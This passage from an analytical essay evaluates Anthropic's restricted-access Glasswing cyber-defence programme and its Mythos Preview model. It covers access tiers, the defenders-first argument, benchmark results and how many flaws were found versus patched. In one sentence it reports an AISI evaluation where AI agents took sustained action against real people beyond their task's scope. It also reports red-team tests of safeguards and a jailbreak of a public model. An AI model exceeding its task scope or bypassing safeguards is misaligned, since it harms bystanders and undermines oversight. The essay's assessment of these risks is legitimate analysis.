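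- Defense Access covers work such as responding to attacks and analysing flaws. Regional hospitals, open-source maintainers and individual researchers can apply.
- Red Team Access adds authorised attempts to break into systems, and is open only to organisations.
- Specialized Access covers tests of power grids, flight systems and similar targets. Anthropic reviews applicants with the US government, and existing Glasswing members move to this level.

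Anthropic tested these limits with simulated attacks. Its safeguards stopped the generally available model at the first prompt every time. They stopped 46 of 50 attempts with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access, where the model completed 34 of 50. With Red Team Access, containment depends on whom Anthropic admits and how well it monitors them.

OpenAI first criticised Anthropic's approach but has since restricted its own strongest cyber models. In its response to Glasswing, quoted in the essay *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, OpenAI promised to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use and who doesn't". In June, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

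### The defenders-first argument

On launch day, Fortune (2026) quoted Anthropic's warning that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to "actors who are committed to deploying them safely" and perhaps beyond them. If attackers will get a powerful model anyway, the argument goes, defenders should have one first. Unlike the general arguments for capability releases, this one supports giving the model to some people and withholding it from others. It has three premises:

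- Rivals will soon have the same capability.
- Defenders can use a head start to repair flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit.
- The company can keep the model away from attackers in the meantime.

Events have supported Anthropic's prediction about rivals. On 2 June, it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that one company, Moonshot AI, already does. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first model with downloadable weights to perform about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Moonshot published the weights in November, so Glasswing's first partners had a head start of roughly seven months over people who rely on such models. Only one company has done this so far, but a single release is enough to spread the capability,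 because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and nobody can recall it.

Selling a model widely might shorten the head start by helping rivals copy it. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges.

The evidence on containment is mixed. The Fable 5 jailbreak concerned a public model, so it is weak evidence of whether Glasswing's partners kept Mythos Preview secure. But trusted access also has risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that during one of its cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained action against real people beyond the scope of their task. Expanding Glasswing from 50 organisations to 200 protected more software but also gave many more employees access to the model.

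### What the model could do

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73% of expert-level security tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish the attack. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

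The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. With their safeguards switched off, two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved a network with stronger security controls in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

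These tests mostly measure attacks, while a defender first needs to find flaws. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding flaws from exploiting them. It combines about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

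The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, disclosures of serious flaws exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. But these organisations were probably also spending much more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

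The safety rationale depends on what Mythos Preview added for defenders. If defenders could have found nearly as many flaws with $100 million of credits for public models, they would have lost little had Mythos Preview been withheld from everyone. Its skill at attack does help defenders somewhat, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why the model raised fewer false alarms, which saves people time.

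Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. This suggests a larger gain, but a better comparison would have given both models the same code and budget.

### From flaws found to flaws fixed

By late May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. A later survey put the total for April to July at 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, including over 33,000 serious ones. Todd notes that only some partners took part in it, and that fewer than half of those disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Companies usually repair their own software privately, so outsiders can't check these figures.

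Anthropic's work on open-source software is easier to follow. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source projects. It gave these totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
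| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The stages overlap, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without the outside review.

Critics cite a lower number of repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (Garrity, 2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the public ledger that accompanies the dashboard. The ledger has 7,349 entries. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), the rest are 4,866 flaws that Anthropic has reported to maintainers, 193 awaiting a report, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries.

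Both counts come from Anthropic's data. The 217 are entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) explains this difference and notes that VulnCheck sells data about security flaws, which may partly explain its sharp tone. Anthropic also sells security products, so neither company is disinterested.

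The choice of denominator matters more. Dividing 217 by all 37,966 candidates gives a repair rate of 0.6%, but maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Dividing 629 by the 5,087 reported flaws is a fairer measure, and the resulting rate of 12% is still low.

Part of the reason is that many reports were recent. The ledger gained 4,613 entries between early September and November, and software companies conventionally allow 90 days before publishing a flaw. But the number marked as fixed rose only from 202 to 217 in those two months, so older reports were also being fixed slowly.

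Anthropic says the main constraint is the time people need to check and repair flaws. By May, some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Customers of Claude Security had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, an older public model. They could work faster because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects often depend on volunteers. This suggests that defenders may gain more from extra maintainers than from a more powerful model.

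False reports use up the same scarce time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor ones. Curl is a hard test, because people and earlier AI tools had already searched its code thoroughly. But the share of real flaws is still far below the 94.2% of reviewed findings listed as real on the dashboard. That figure covers only findings that outside firms checked, and it includes duplicates and flaws maintainers don't intend to fix.

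Anthropic has since given maintainers more of the checking to do. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects that ask for it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company's staff and partners had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates. The company had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted everything. These maintainers agreed to this, but the time they spend on false reports is still a drawback. If each false report takes two hours to dismiss, 1,000 of them would take one person about a year of work.

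### Measuring the harm prevented

Finding a software flaw prevents harm only if an attacker would have exploited it, a maintainer repairs it, and users install the repair in time. Anthropic acknowledges that the dashboard does not track whether users install the repair.

Suppose, with invented figures, that defenders find 1,000 serious flaws and users install repairs for 150 of them before attackers get a similar model. If that model would find 40% of the 1,000, attackers can exploit about 340 flaws instead of 400, so the project found 1,000 flaws but prevented attackers from exploiting about 60. The benefit would be larger if defenders repaired the most dangerous flaws first, and smaller if they would have fixed some of the flaws without the project.

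Glasswing deserves little credit for finding a flaw that someone else has already found. But a high number of these duplicates shows that other people can find the same flaws, which supports Anthropic's warning about attackers.

Attack records are just as ambiguous, because attacks would be rare whether the project was successful or unnecessary. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity sees this as evidence against the claim that the flaws were dangerous, but users may have installed the repairs in time, or attackers may have had easier targets.

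A comparison group would help to tell them apart. Anthropic admitted organisations in stages, so researchers could compare successful attacks on early participants with those on similar organisations that joined later, although the groups would differ because Anthropic chose the first partners for their importance. OSS Scanner would allow a cleaner test if more projects apply than Anthropic can scan at once. Anthropic could choose the order at random and compare how many serious flaws remain open after six months in projects scanned earlier and later. To find out what the stronger model adds, it could scan some projects with Mythos and others with a public model on the same budget.

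Anthropic could also publish how long users take to install each patch. That delay matters more as models get better at exploiting flaws, because publishing a patch can show attackers where the flaw was. The company plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline may lead maintainers to fix flaws faster, but if they miss it, attackers will learn about the flaws sooner.

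### Marketing and precaution

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the project worked mainly as publicity. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called it a "fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding the details. He was right that outsiders could not check most of the results, but the same lack of data makes his denial hard to support. Publishing the details of unrepaired flaws would also have helped attackers.

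Anthropic partly solves this problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of the details of each finding in the ledger. When it later releases the details, outsiders can check that it hasn't changed them. The hash can't show that a flaw was serious, but it makes it harder to invent or improve findings afterwards.

Other sceptics argue that the model itself was nothing special. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* cites tests in which small, cheap models reproduced much of the analysis of flaws that Anthropic had highlighted. However, the testers had first isolated the relevant code, and locating it in a large program may be the hardest part. The testers could answer that small models are cheap enough to run on the whole program. Neither the tests nor this answer undermines the stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was better at exploiting flaws.

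The way Anthropic announced the project also made people suspicious. It could have arranged access quietly and let AISI describe the danger, but it launched a polished website with famous partners. But organisations outside the project needed a warning too, and a company interested only in sales would not normally withhold its best product. How much Anthropic gave up by withholding the model depends partly on whether it had enough computing power to serve the public at the time.

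Oxide, a computer company that joined the project, said it would "lunge at" any chance to make its products more secure, and pointed out that the model reveals existing flaws and doesn't create them. Joining also gave Oxide early access to a leading model, so its enthusiasm doesn't show that the restrictions were necessary. But its account is consistent with the project being both useful to defenders and good publicity for Anthropic.

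### Which parts the safety rationale covers

The defenders-first argument justifies the restricted release in April fairly well. Rivals did catch up quickly, but partners such as Mozilla repaired real flaws first. The benefit looks smaller when compared with spending the same money on public models, but giving access to 50 organisations also carried much less risk than selling to everyone. The argument applies only to security work, so if partners also used Mythos Preview for ordinary programming, that use needs a separate justification. Anthropic could help evaluators by publishing how much of the usage was defensive.

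The June expansion has similar support, because an attack on a water or power company could harm people who never chose to use AI. Claude Security also has a strong case, because its customers pay for the safety function itself and the product includes little else. Adding Mythos 5 requires evidence that it leads to more or better repairs than the public models customers were already using.

The cyber-defence argument mostly does not apply to the public release of Fable 5. The release gave defenders no head start, since attackers could sign up on the same day. Anthropic also cannot claim credit for security work that the model's safeguards block. Fable 5 may help ordinary programmers write safer code, and its revenue may help pay for free scans, but Anthropic would have to show both. Otherwise, the company has to defend Fable 5 as a commercial product whose benefits outweigh the risk of another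 jailbreak.

The programme that replaced Glasswing in October corrects one weakness by letting small hospitals and individual researchers apply, but Anthropic still holds most of the power to decide who gets access. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* had already warned that a badly designed Glasswing could become a cartel, with competitors having to beg for licences. An independent body could hear appeals from applicants Anthropic rejects.

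The programme also gives approved users access to Anthropic's future models. The original argument concerned one model and a temporary gap, so each new model needs its own justification. As of 2 November, maintainers had not yet patched 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Until they catch up, people who can repair flaws will do more for defence than a model that finds more flaws in the same projects.
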